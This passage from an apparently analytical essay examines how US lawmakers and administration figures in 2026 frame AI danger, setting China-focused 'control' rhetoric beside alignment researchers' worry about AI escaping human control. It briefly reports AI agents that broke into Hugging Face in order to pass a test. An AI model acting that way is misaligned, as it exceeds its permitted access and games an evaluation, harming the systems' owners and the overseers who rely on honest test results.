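Republican leaders mostly looked for measures that wouldn't slow America down. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said in mid-September that Congress could put guardrails around the more serious threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead". *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in* (2026) sets his remark beside Trump's view that the fear of AI is a hoax. Thune's position would appeal to both China hawks and alignment researchers until a guardrail slowed someone down. The day after he spoke, Senator Bernie Sanders held a private briefing for senators of both parties. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* lists the speakers as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

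Vice President Vance had been one of the more worried people in the administration. In April, after a White House briefing on Anthropic's Mythos model, he called the heads of the leading AI companies and told them, "We all need to work together on this," according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*. The model's skill at hacking had alarmed him. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reported in early September that he was uneasy about people treating AI as a person. Neither concern was about humans losing control of AI.

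By the end of the month, he had addressed that fear more directly. An IANS headline read "AI won't become Skynet, says Vance," referring to the military computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. The comparison makes the researchers' concern easy to dismiss, but ruling out Skynet doesn't answer it, because a system can get out of control without hating people or commanding an army. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so only to pass a test.

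After the break-in, the House hawks kept investigating China. Moolenaar's November report was about American companies that depend on Chinese models. A House cybersecurity subcommittee that helped with that investigation held a hearing on AI security in 2026. Its chair opened the hearing by promising to consider distillation and the spread of Chinese models into American software, according to a transcript from Tech Policy Press. Of the ten most recent hearings on the China committee's official list, going back to July 2025, only one has AI in its title, "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge".

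### Adopted, added or rejected?

Hardly any hawks have replaced their own meaning with the researchers', but some have added it. Hawley is the clearest case, because his 2025 bill with Richard Blumenthal covers both dangers. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi and Beall had also added it by June 2025. Siskind has added part of it, since she accepts that American agents can get out but attributes this to the company's decisions.

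A larger group, including Moolenaar and Mast, still uses "control" and "security" to talk about China and says little about the danger that worries alignment researchers. This is weak evidence of what they believe, because a committee on China will naturally hold hearings about China, and Republicans may be reluctant to contradict a president who calls the fear a hoax.

Party affiliation may explain as much as hawkishness does. Democrats had no power to negotiate with Xi, so they risked little by asking Trump for an agreement, and refusing would have put him in an awkward position. After the November elections, Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, said that China's Communist Party didn't want "rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans did (Robles and DiMolfetta 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*). A hawk could agree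 with him and still doubt that Beijing would keep a promise.

Outright rejection has come mainly from the White House, though not consistently. In the September accord, the administration asked companies to watch their systems, but it and most hawks in Congress have refused to ask them to slow down. The main exception is Hawley's bill, which would fine companies for skipping the government's tests even if a Chinese rival was about to release an equally good model.
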